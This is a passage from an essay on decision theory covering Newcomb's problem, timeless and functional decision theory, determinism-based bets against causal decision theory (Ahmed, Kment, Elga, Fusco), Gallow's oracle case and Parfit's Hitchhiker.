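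A predictor need not run an exact copy of Andy. The young Gauss summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one, and a predictor might find a similar short cut to Andy's answer. It might also simulate him in rooms of every colour except green, the colour of the real room. If 999 in 1,000 of the simulated Andys take one box, the real Andy very probably will too, unless wall colour affects how he decides. When a prediction is only probable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability to it. At 99% accuracy, this gives the same figures as the evidential calculation.

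The example is also a problem for the tickle defence. Eells held that an agent who knows the beliefs and desires behind her act learns nothing new from the act itself. Andy could know his exact state at 7AM and still learn from his choice what is in the box, because he had not worked out what that state would lead him to do. Eells could reply that Andy will have worked this out by the time he finishes deliberating, but by then he is no longer comparing options.

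### Why nothing in the past changes

Every physical arrow in Andy's graph runs forwards in time. The logical node has arrows to events at different times but, like the product of 678 and 987, has no date itself. Pearl's theorem still holds, because setting the output changes the probabilities only of what lies downstream of it. But Andy gives up the fixed-past premise. He treats the box as certainly full under one option and certainly empty under the other, without supposing that his act at 8AM causes anything at 7AM.

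Yudkowsky, like Lewis, objects to saying that we "change" something that only ever has one value, and he would drop such talk from decision theory. He discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem by the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, in which the box contains a large number written on a slip of paper. The player wins the million if the number is prime, and the predictor chose a prime if and only if it expected one-boxing. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either. He prefers to say that the decision *determines* what the predictor did.

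A two-boxer can accept what Yudkowsky says about change, but his claim that the decision determines the forecast is more contentious. The output of Andy's computation may determine both his act and the forecast, but that alone doesn't show that Andy, at 8AM, determines the output.

### From belief to choice

Yudkowsky stresses that one can use his graphs to calculate probabilities without adopting his decision rule. A causal decision theorist can keep the logical node and intervene on the physical act. This cuts the arrow from the node to the act, so the probability q for the box's contents doesn't change and two-boxing is $1,000 better, as in the top row of the table.

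The calculators are compatible with either procedure. If the product were 669168, both screens would show 669168, but if someone painted 669168 over the Mongolian screen, the Neptunian screen would still show 669186. We can't tell from the correlation between the screens whether a choice resembles a change in the product or a change to one screen.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, illustrates the difference with two programmers. Two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. If the other program cooperates with probability p, the causal calculation gives 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. A calculation that sets the output of both programs together gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Soares and Fallenstein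 accept the causal answer for a programmer who can rewrite one copy after it is made, since the other copy doesn't change. They reject it for a programmer who is writing the code that both copies will run. A defender of timeless decision theory has to show that a deliberating agent is more like the second programmer.

The best argument for this is that Andy's deliberation is the computation itself, not something that controls it from outside. When he weighs the boxes and settles on one, the computation is reaching its output, and the copy reaches the same output by the same steps. His hand could take one box after the copy took both only if one of the two runs went wrong, and Andy can't decide to make that happen. An agent who compares acts while holding the copy's choice fixed is therefore comparing options she doesn't have.

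Yudkowsky goes further and accuses the causal theorist of imagining a world she knows to be inconsistent, in which one computation has two outputs. This seems too strong, because Lewis's account of counterfactuals allows a small miracle shortly before the act. A world in which Andy's hardware fails to follow his program at 7:59 is odd but consistent. It would still be strange to choose between boxes by asking how one would fare after a malfunction, much as it was strange to consult random fluctuations in one's muscles. Yudkowsky's own agent has to imagine her computation giving outputs it doesn't give, and critics later raised this as a difficulty.

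He also has to explain why Andy should intervene on the output instead of treating it as evidence. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* takes an example from Gary Drescher, who had written on Newcomb's problem in his book *Good and Real*. An agent knows that she always picks the most valuable action, and has found one worth 7. She then considers another, worth 6. If she treats choosing it as evidence, she can infer that it is worth at least 7, or she wouldn't choose it. Intervening blocks this inference by cutting the output off from whatever led to it, while everything that depends on the output is still recalculated.

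With the same cut, the agent chews gum, as causal decision theory recommends. The gene affects which computation a person runs, so it is upstream of the output, and its probability is the same whatever the output is. In 1969 Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases of this kind. Timeless decision theory answers that the million depends on the output of the agent's computation, while the gene does not. Like Eells, Yudkowsky assumes that the agent can observe what she wants, so the theory as he stated it does not cover Beth, who never noticed her craving.

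One of the less persuasive arguments in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper is that causal decision theorists make an exception of themselves. Bob watches a thousand games and rightly expects a full box whenever a player takes only one, but he ignores that connection when he makes his own choice. Bob can answer that he treats everyone alike. He would use his own choice to bet on what is in his box, as he does with other players, and he thinks every player who took one box gave up $1,000, just as he would have.

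The other argument is that a timeless agent's predictions can be tested. If she takes both boxes once, out of curiosity, she gets the $1,000 she predicted. A causal agent who has seen a full box in 63 games out of 100 might take both boxes and add a $100 side bet that returns $500 if the box is full. She would expect to gain $215 and would lose her stake. This is the same problem as in the four-button case, and the same remedy is available. An evidential agent would also pass the test, and Yudkowsky grants that no experiment can show what would have followed from a decision nobody made.

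Drescher wondered whether the theory just assumes its answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that changing one instance of a computation changes them all. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky replied that we need the logical node to model the calculators, whatever we think about Newcomb's problem, and that his theory follows from there. This justifies including the node but not intervening on it. Drescher, who admired the theory, suggested restating it as a rule about what would be true if a physical agent acted differently. Restated this way, it is an alternative to causal decision theory's way of choosing what to hold fixed, and we can ask why we should prefer it.

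A causal decision theorist's own principles give her reason to adopt the timeless rule for only some predictions. Suppose that at 7AM she can rewrite the way she makes decisions. She will adopt the timeless rule for predictions that depend on her state after 7AM, because doing so will cause those predictions to be favourable. She will keep the causal rule for predictions based on her earlier state, since nothing she does now affects them.

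### What a logically omniscient agent would know

Yudkowsky concedes that the calculators would not puzzle an ideal reasoner. Someone logically omniscient, who knew every consequence of her beliefs, could inspect the machines and know what both screens were going to show. Given the physical facts, seeing one screen would give her no further evidence about the other. He regards assigning probabilities to the outputs of computations as a way of dealing with our lack of logical omniscience.

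This looks like a damaging admission, because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. A causal decision theorist could say that the correlation results from limited computing power, which a theory of perfect rationality may ignore. But appealing to an ideal reasoner does little to help her, because an omniscient Andy who had inspected himself and the experimenters' plan at 7AM would already know which boxes he was going to take and whether the million would be there. He would learn nothing about the box from his act, so screening off would hold for him, but he would have no open choice to apply it to.

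An agent's own decision is also harder to predict than the product of two numbers. You can multiply 678 by 987 on paper before the screens light up, but Andy can't learn his decision in advance that way, because working out what he will decide is deliberating. A faster processor would only make him decide sooner, so even a very capable agent has to compare her options before she knows which one she will take.

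Given this admission, Yudkowsky cannot claim to have found a dependence in nature that physics leaves out. The correlation is in the credences of people who know about the machines but not the answer. An omniscient observer could still explain that the screens agree because both calculators multiply the same numbers, but no correlation in her credences would require an arrow. She would have to justify the arrow by saying what the screens would show if the product were different.

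Yudkowsky also needs an account of how limited reasoners should assign probabilities to the outputs of computations, and for the time being he suggests asking a human mathematician. Causal graphs are not ideal for this either. In a causal chain from A through B and C to D, someone who knows A may still learn about D by observing B. But if A *proves* B, B proves C and C proves D, anyone who knows A and can follow the proofs has nothing left to learn about D. For this reason, he calls his own treatment of imperfect predictors "somewhat ad-hoc". Five years later, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* reported that there was still no satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning.

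## Determinism and bets on the past, from 2013

Yudkowsky's Andy gives up the fixed-past premise because a copy of him ran an hour before he chose. Since 2013, academic philosophers have found problems with the premise in cases that involve neither a copy nor a logical node. These cases require only that the agent believe in determinism, the view that the complete state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, settles its state at every other time.

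Suppose determinism is true and you keep your hand down. The state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature then entail that you keep it down. To ask what would have happened had you raised it, you have to imagine either a different 1900 or a breach of the laws. McNamara (2024) points out in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* that the standard theory of counterfactuals has this consequence for any difference in the present. Lewis preferred a breach, a small miracle just before the act, and Pearl's operator also leaves everything earlier unchanged.

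A causal decision theorist has as much reason to hold the laws fixed as the past, since she can influence neither. Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) explains why she can't hold both fixed. Several facts can each be outside her control even though together they entail something she does control. Under determinism, the past and the laws are such facts, because together they entail her act.

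### Ahmed's bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this conflict into a choice between two bets. In his draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that determinism is true and that she is still free to take either bet. Both bets are on P, the proposition that the world yesterday was in a state that would cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
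| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

P is about yesterday, so Suzie has no influence over it. If she follows the fixed-past premise, she uses a single credence, q, to evaluate both bets:

U(Bet 1) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(Bet 2) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whatever the past was like. But if she takes Bet 1, yesterday's state was not one that would cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2 and that causal decision theory is wrong.

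The table resembles Newcomb's, except that Suzie can't win the $10. In Newcomb's problem, a 99% accurate predictor sometimes errs, so someone who takes both boxes may still find the million. The causal calculation counts the $10 in favor of Bet 1, although Suzie knows she can't win it by taking that bet. Solomon argues in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that we cannot assign a sensible utility to such an inconsistent combination of act and state. Yet the reasoning behind two-boxing gives the combination a probability above zero, so it can't be dropped from the calculation.

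The difference also weakens one of the better arguments for two-boxing, which appeals to a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Suzie's friend would need to know yesterday's complete state and the laws. The friend could truthfully say that Bet 1 has the higher payoff given what she knows about P. But if she knows that P is true, she also knows that Suzie will take Bet 2, so she is recommending a bet she knows Suzie won't take. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the friend can see the million and then watch the agent take both boxes.

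Schwarz does not share Ahmed's view of the case. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, he leans, if anything, towards the causal option. He thinks Ahmed's other bet poses the serious challenge.

### The bet on the laws

In this case, also from 2013, an agent must affirm or deny D, a deterministic theory such as Newtonian mechanics. She cares only about speaking the truth, so a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0. Suppose that she is 90% confident in D, and that she thinks she is equally likely to affirm or deny it, whether or not it is true. Surely she should affirm it. But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, shows that she will never prefer to affirm it if she evaluates her answers using Lewis's counterfactuals. With these numbers, his argument runs as follows:

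| Actual situation | Probability | If she affirmed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she will affirm it | 45% | True answer | True answer |
| D is true and she will deny it | 45% | False answer | False answer |
| D is false | 10% | False answer | True answer |

In the top row, D is true and she is going to affirm it, so she could have denied it only by a miracle. The miracle would have made D false, so her denial would have been true. For the same reason, in the middle row, D would have been false if she had affirmed it. Affirming is therefore worth 0.45 and denying 0.55.

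The gap equals her credence that D is false, so greater confidence in D shrinks it but never reverses it. Knowing what she will do doesn't reverse it either. If she is certain that she will affirm D, affirming is worth 0.9 and denying is worth 1. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, conclude that under the standard theory people should deny Newtonian physics however confident they are of it.

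Cian Dorr and others would instead keep the laws fixed and let the past differ, perhaps only very slightly. This means giving up the fixed-past premise. Kment agrees that this approach gives the right answer to both of Ahmed's bets, but he finds another bet that causes the same problem. Let P be the proposition that the laws, combined with the state the universe was *actually* in at noon yesterday, entail that you keep your hand down. "Actually" ties P to the real state of the universe, even when you imagine a different one. If you also keep the laws fixed, P has the same truth value whichever act you suppose. Suppose that raising your hand has the payoffs of Bet 1 and keeping it down has those of Bet 2. As before, raising your hand looks $9 better but is certain to lose $1.

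In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Brian Hedden accepts that, under determinism, either the past or the laws depend counterfactually on what you do, although you can't cause either to be different. He concludes that decision theory should be about counterfactuals rather than causes. If he is right about the dependence, the usual defence of the fixed-past premise has a gap, because even if acts have no effects on the past, it doesn't follow that the past would have been the same if you had acted differently.

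### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proved that the difficulty does not depend on any particular account of counterfactuals. His agent is more than 50% confident in D and can raise her hand or keep it down. He gives her the same credences in two decision problems.

In "Betting on the laws", she wants to speak the truth, and she affirms D by raising her hand or denies it by keeping her hand down. In "Newcomb on the past", she cares instead about H, a claim about the state of the world at the first moment of 1900. Together, H and D entail that she raises her hand now. She values the truth of H at M and keeping her hand down at a smaller amount, T. If M is a million and T a thousand, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the full box and keeping her hand down in place of taking both boxes. A causal decision theorist will want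 to raise her hand in "Betting on the laws" and keep it down in "Newcomb on the past".

Elga's linking assumption is that the value of an option A is its expected value under P_A, the probabilities the agent arrives at by supposing A. He requires only that P_A be a set of probabilities on which A is certain, and that the same method of supposing apply in both problems. Evidential decision theory satisfies this assumption, as do the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis. Since the agent's credences are the same in both problems, so are her suppositional probabilities:

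| She supposes that she | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, H is true exactly when she raises her hand.

When she bets on the laws, raising her hand is worth a, the probability that D is true if she raises it. Keeping it down is worth d + f, the probability that D is false if she keeps it down. She should raise her hand only if a > d + f.

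In Newcomb on the past, keeping her hand down has to be better no matter how large M is compared with T. If supposing that she raises it made H even slightly more probable, a large enough M would outweigh T. So a + b ≤ d, and therefore a ≤ d. But a can't be both greater than d + f and no greater than d, so no theory that meets Elga's assumption gives the causal decision theorist both of the answers she wants.

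Elga also adapts an argument of Solomon's to prove a result that bears directly on the fixed-past premise. An agent who is more than 50% confident in D cannot keep her probabilities for both D and H fixed across her options. Take an agent who is 90% confident in D whichever act she supposes. If she supposes that she raises her hand, H is true whenever D is, so H has a probability of at least 90%. If she supposes that she keeps it down, H is false whenever D is true, so H has a probability of at most 10%. Her probability for H, a claim about 1900, must therefore differ between her options by at least 80 percentage points.

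Elga discusses several ways out but commits to none. One is to say that a choice can influence the laws, which is easier to believe on a deflationary view of laws. Another is to vary what we hold fixed when we suppose an act, keeping the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed in Newcomb on the past. That would require a rule for problems that combine the two, and Elga sees no obvious one.

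### Credences that change during deliberation

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, rejects the step from shared credences at the start of deliberation to shared credences at the end. Her example is a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left the resident $10 in Hoboken if it predicted staying, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted going. The resident begins 75% confident that it predicted staying, so staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going $3.75. The resident therefore leans towards staying, becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and stays.

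In another problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it predicted that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is better by $5, however confident she is that the $20 is there. She takes the bus, and on the way she becomes more confident that the $20 isn't there. She started both problems with the same credences but acted on different ones.

Likewise, Elga's agent might become confident that H is true when betting on the laws, and that it is false in Newcomb on the past. Fusco concludes that the proof rules out making both choices with the same final credences, but not with the same initial ones. If the agent faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up, and keeping her hand down no longer dominates unless T exceeds the prize for a correct bet on D. A causal decision theorist can then choose either option without contradicting her view of Newcomb's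 problem.

For Fusco, the past stays fixed in the usual causal sense. The agent's credence in H may change as she deliberates, but at any given moment, supposing one act rather than another doesn't change it. This reply seems incomplete, because Elga's further result concerns one set of credences at one moment and so applies at every stage of deliberation. As long as the agent is more than 50% confident in D, she can't hold both D and H fixed, however her credence in H has changed. Fusco takes no stand on whether the past or the laws would have been different. She argues that the right choice in a deterministic version of the Hoboken problem doesn't depend on the answer. The answer does seem to matter in the bet on the laws, where Lewis's miracles favour denying D even for an agent who is certain that she will affirm it.

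### Options that the past may rule out

Kment revises causal decision theory itself. He thinks an agent should hold fixed whatever her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and should estimate how valuable each option is likely to be on the assumption that these facts leave it possible. If they rule an option out, he thinks there is no good answer to how valuable it would have been. Bet 1 is possible for Suzie only if P is false, in which case she loses $1. Bet 2 is possible only if P is true, in which case she wins $1, so on Kment's view she should take Bet 2.

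On the bet about the laws, Kment usually agrees with Ahmed that the agent should affirm a theory she believes. But he describes an exception, in which an agent divides her credence among three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Can she affirm D? | Can she deny D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and the past determines that she denies it | 60% | No | Yes |
| D is true and the past determines that she affirms it | 10% | Yes | No |
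| D is false and nothing determines her answer | 30% | Yes | Yes |

She gives a total credence of 40% to hypotheses on which affirming D is possible, and D is true on a quarter of that 40%. She gives a total of 90% to hypotheses on which denying D is possible, and D is false on a third of that 90%. On Kment's theory, she should therefore deny D, although she is 70% confident that it is true. He finds this plausible on reflection. But it is in tension with the simple thought that made the bet on the laws a counterexample, that someone who wants to speak the truth should affirm what she believes.

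Under Kment's theory, the agent never considers a past that she is certain did not happen, but she can give a claim about the past different probabilities under different options. Suzie gives P a probability of 0 when she evaluates Bet 1 and a probability of 1 when she evaluates Bet 2. The actual past stays fixed, whatever it was, but the fixed-past premise fails because it requires a claim about the past to have the same probability under every option.

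### Law-abiding causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, stay closer to the orthodox theory. They begin with the usual counterfactuals and ignore those that are irrelevant to deliberation. If the agent is certain that an act and an outcome together would break the actual laws, she gives that outcome no weight and scales up the weights of the others. Suzie can therefore ignore winning $10 with Bet 1 and losing $10 with Bet 2, which leaves a loss of $1 with Bet 1 and a gain of $1 with Bet 2. Their counterfactuals keep the past as it was, but ignoring the irrelevant ones has the same effect on Suzie's probability for P as Kment's rule.

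Kment objects that the filter misses some cases. In one such case, you are certain of determinism, and someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 60% chance of tails, but you haven't seen the result. Raising your hand wins $1 if the coin landed heads *or* the past and the laws determined that you would keep your hand down. Keeping it down wins $1 if the coin landed tails *and* the past and the laws determined that you would keep it down. If you raise your hand, they didn't determine that you would keep it down, so you win only on heads, with probability 40%. If you keep it down, you win on tails, with probability 60%. But winning and losing are each compatible with the laws under either act, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule filters out no possibilities. It therefore recommends raising your hand, as does the orthodox theory, which values that act at 40 cents more than keeping your hand down.

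Their rule also fails to give the right answer when the agent bets on the laws, and Williamson and Sandgren's later paper addresses this. One of their suggestions is to evaluate an act by imagining an impossible world in which the past and the laws are exactly as they actually are, yet the agent acts otherwise. This requires supposing a contradiction. Another is to deny that the bet on the laws is a genuine decision. As Kment notes, neither suggestion handles the bet on the past by itself, so they would have to combine either one with their earlier filter.

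James Joyce had made a related proposal in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He argued that if D is true, the agent has no real choice, so she should deliberate as if D were false. Kment replies with an example in which the agent is highly confident that determinism is true and must bet on it or against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should consider only the case in which determinism is false, and so bet against it to win $1.

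### Prophecies

The fixed-past premise also needs amending if information can travel back from the future. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines an oracle who perceives future events, so those events cause her earlier prophecies. On Christmas Eve, you and your sister each have a wrapped gift. One holds a toy and the other a lump of coal. You may put a decorative sticker on either, and the oracle announces that the gift you put it on contains the toy.

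Gallow thinks that you have no reason to put the sticker on your own gift, tempting as it is, because the sticker has no effect on what is inside. Suppose your gift has the toy and you put the sticker on it. If you had put it on your sister's gift instead, hers would still have contained coal. You can't reach this answer if you hold the prophecy fixed and assume that it would still have been true. Gallow allows the prophecy to vary because it is an effect of where you put the sticker, even though it came first.

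Gallow holds fixed everything causally independent of the choice, including future events. Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, to win $100 on heads or lose $50 on tails, and the oracle has foretold tails. The odds alone give the bet an expected value of $25. Gallow holds fixed both the odds and the result of the toss, so the bet is a certain loss of $50.

In effect, Gallow gives up the fixed-past premise as a rule about dates but keeps Lewis's wider rule of holding fixed whatever the agent doesn't influence. The wider rule doesn't resolve the problem of determinism. The state of the world in 1900 and the laws are both causally independent of your hand, so the rule requires you to hold both fixed, and Elga showed that someone confident in deterministic laws can't do that.

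### What this means for the two boxes

Someone can accept Ahmed's verdict about Suzie and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suzie has reason to avoid Bet 1 because she can't win it, but if the predictor is fallible, an agent may be able to take both boxes and find the million without breaking the laws of nature. Sandgren and Williamson hoped to preserve two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, but Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their theory succeeds.

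Letting the past vary doesn't automatically help the one-boxer. If we hold the laws of nature fixed and suppose a different act, the complete state of the world in 1900 must have been different, but perhaps only in the positions of a few particles. Such a small difference need not change what the predictor forecast or put in the box. So the premise that a choice cannot bear on the past could be false of the past's exact state and still true of the forecast.

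Kment's theory is less favourable to two-boxing. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent starts out 50% confident that the box is full. If she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is certain that they make one choice 99.99% likely without determining it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Kment accepts this abrupt change. In the first case, she can infer from the assumption that one-boxing is possible that she will one-box, which is strong evidence that the box is full. In the second, she already knows that both options are possible, so the assumption gives her no new evidence.

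If she is unsure whether her choice is determined, Kment averages the two calculations. Suppose the predictor is equally accurate either way and she is evenly undecided between one-boxing and two-boxing. The average then favors one-boxing if her credence that her choice is determined exceeds about 0.2%. Few people could rule out determinism that confidently, so under these assumptions nearly everyone should take one box according to Kment's version of causal decision theory. A two-boxer may well count this against his amendment.

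Ahmed's bets give her no independent reason to accept that result. Suzie's choice is connected to yesterday only because determinism connects every event to the whole past. The bets show that she can't treat both the past and the laws as independent of her act, but a one-boxer still has to explain why the predictor's forecast should be among the things that vary with the choice.

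## Functional decision theory and past facts already observed, 2017–2023

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, gave one-boxers an explanation of why the forecast should vary with the choice, namely that both result from the same computation. Under their theory, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and pick the output that leads to the best outcome. The theory keeps the logical node of timeless decision theory but is more explicit about how the agent should treat her observations. She may let a past fact vary with her choice even after she has observed it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defended the theory in an academic journal.

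### Subjunctive dependence

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function. Two events are connected in this way if they would vary together because the same computation produces both, as with the screens of the two calculators. Causal dependence is a special case, so if a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively connected, because buying a green one for Paris would have made no difference to the one in Tokyo.

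As in timeless decision theory, the predictor doesn't have to run a copy of the agent. Levinstein and Soares allow that Death might consult an appointment book, provided the book reliably records where the agent will go. But a good track record is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed functional decision theorist who knows this will take both boxes, because the output of her decision procedure has no bearing on her eye colour.

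Yudkowsky and Soares did not define the relation strictly, so Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, suggested a definition for them. B subjunctively depends on A if any of the following holds:

- A and B describe events, and B depends causally on A.
- A states what an agent's decision function outputs for some input, and B is a logical consequence of A.
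- A states what the function outputs, and B describes the agent's physical act.

The clause about logical consequence causes trouble. A function has only one output for a given input, so it is logically false that it has any other, and in classical logic everything follows from a logical falsehood. An agent could therefore "prove" that an option she is going to reject would bring her any sum she likes. Barnett takes this as a reason to abandon the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lack of a satisfactory account of such counterfactuals is the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, but they consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician can accept whatever follows from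 the assumption, whereas the agent has to leave most of the world as it was and change only what depends on her output. Functional decision theorists currently specify those dependencies by hand.

### Three formulas

Let x be what the agent has observed, and let F(x) be the logical node for the output of her decision procedure when she has observed x. The three theories calculate the expected utility of an option A as follows, where each sum runs over the possible outcomes O:

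Evidential: Σ P(O | A, x) × u(O)

Causal: Σ P(O | do(act = A), x) × u(O)

Functional: Σ P(O | do(F(x) = A)) × u(O)

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory recommend the same choice when the act causes everything that correlates with it. In Newcomb's problem, the functional formula gives the same figures as the evidential one.

Functional decision theorists depart from the causal formula by intervening on the output of the decision procedure and by not treating the observation x as evidence. A causal decision theorist revises her probabilities when she learns something new, whereas a functional decision theorist keeps her earlier probabilities and intervenes on a different node, the one for her output given what she has just learned. Her observation still affects what she does, but her calculation still includes the cases in which she would have observed something else.

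In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make. She finds the policy with the highest expected utility and then does what it prescribes for the observation she has actually made. Arbital's online guide, *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, states the theory in this form. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, the two versions give different advice only in some problems with several agents.

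### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal decision theorists of relying on interventions that could not occur. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem never makes a mistake. Carl, a causal decision theorist, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. He says he would have received nothing if he had taken only one, because he assumes the empty box would still have been empty. He is therefore imagining that an infallible predictor gets this very decision wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays the wrong sum while the laws of arithmetic stay the same.

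Levinstein and Soares use an example of Ahmed's to show how such reasoning can lead to a bad choice. In this version of Death in Damascus, the journey to Aleppo is free and Carl values his life at $1,000. Death can foresee where Carl will go unless Carl decides by tossing a truly random coin, which he can buy for $1. He has an even chance of surviving with the coin and is certain to die without it. Let p be Carl's credence that Death will be in Damascus. He values staying in Damascus at $1,000(1 − p) and going to Aleppo at $1,000p, so one of the two always looks worth at least $500. Buying the coin is worth only $499 to him after its price, so he doesn't buy it.

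Levinstein and Soares concede that some version of causal decision theory might recommend the coin. They therefore offer another case that applies to every standard version. In this case, Carl can also climb Mount Olympus. If Death finds him there, he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $500 to him after the cost of the climb.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
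| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, so Carl goes to one of them and dies with nothing. A functional decision theorist considers only the cases in which Death is wherever she is. In those cases each city is worth $0 and Olympus is worth $500, so she climbs Olympus. Causal decision theorists can object that she has taken a dominated option. But "dominated" means worse with Death's location held fixed, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance. If so, dominance can't settle which way of supposing is right.

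The examples are more persuasive than the charge of impossibility. A causal decision theorist can again appeal to a small miracle just before the act, whereas the functional decision theorist has to suppose something logically false. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that both sides imagine impossible things, and rest their case on who ends up better off. According to the guide on Arbital, anyone who must imagine 91 being prime should at least imagine it being prime everywhere, rather than prime in one place and composite in another. That preference makes sense for someone already thinking about algorithms, but a causal decision theorist can say that she is imagining only a different movement of her hand, a point conceded in the guide.

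### Parfit's Hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit a problem in which the agent, unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, knows what the predictor did when she chooses. She is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't enforce payment, but he can read her intentions with 99% accuracy. She cares only about her money and her own survival, which she values at $1,000,000. He drives her to town, and she must then decide whether to pay.

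Causal and evidential decision theorists both say that the agent should not pay once she is in town. She is already safe, so paying leaves her with $999,000 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000. Refusing would be evidence that the driver had misjudged her, but not that he had left her behind, because she can see that he didn't. However, people who reason this way will probably never reach town, because a driver who reads them correctly will leave them in the desert.

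Functional decision theorists compare the two policies from the start, counting death in the desert as zero:

pay on arrival: 0.99 × 999,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $989,010

refuse on arrival: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

The policy of paying is better whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

The hitchhiker has a clear reason to want to be disposed to pay while she is still in the desert, but it is less obvious why she should pay once she is in town. Functional decision theorists answer that she is still making the choice the driver was trying to predict. The driver was estimating the output of her decision procedure for the input "I am now in town", and she is now computing that output. When she supposes that it is "refuse", she also supposes that the driver would probably have predicted this and driven off without her. She uses the observation that she is in town to identify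 which node to set, but does not raise the probability of rescue to 100% in her calculation.

| Calculation made in town | Probability of rescue if she pays | Probability of rescue if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 100% | 100% |
| Evidential | 100% | 100% |
| Functional | 99% | 1% |

Functional decision theory rejects the fixed-past premise more strongly than evidential decision theory does. An evidential decision theorist lets the probability of a past event vary between her options only while she is uncertain about the event. Once she is certain that the driver rescued her, she assigns the rescue a probability of 100% whether she pays or not. A functional decision theorist who is just as certain of the rescue still lets its probability differ by 98 percentage points between paying and not paying.

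The natural objection is that if the hitchhiker refused to pay now, she would still be in town, $1,000 richer. The reply on Arbital is that she doesn't believe refusing would make her vanish into the desert. She uses a different rule for imagining what would happen if she acted otherwise. Nobody can observe those alternatives to show that her rule is false, and a critic who faults it for disagreeing with the causal rule assumes the point in dispute.

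That is a fair reply, but it comes with a test that functional decision theory seems to fail. According to the same guide, what an agent imagines happening should match reality at least for the action she actually takes. Causal decision theorists fail this test in Newcomb's problem, where they may expect hundreds of thousands of dollars from taking both boxes and then find $1,000. But when the agent is already in town, the functional calculation values paying at $989,010, although she knows she will have $999,000 left if she pays. The lower figure is correct as an assessment of a policy by someone who has not yet met the driver, but it does not describe her present situation.

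It also matters here that the driver can make mistakes. If he never did, no refuser could reach town, just as Ahmed's Suzie could not win $10 with Bet 1, and an agent who counted on keeping the fare would be counting on something impossible. If he is 99% accurate, one refuser in a hundred reaches town and keeps the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from precommitment. In the desert, a follower of any of the three theories would gladly bind herself to pay. They hold that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. Barnett, who is sympathetic to the conclusion, gives a counterexample to the principle. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. People who registered their interest last year get $100 off, but you can't remember whether you did. The best plan would have been to register and then join, for a gain of $50.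 But if you are only 30% confident that you registered, joining now has an expected value of −$20, so you should not join.

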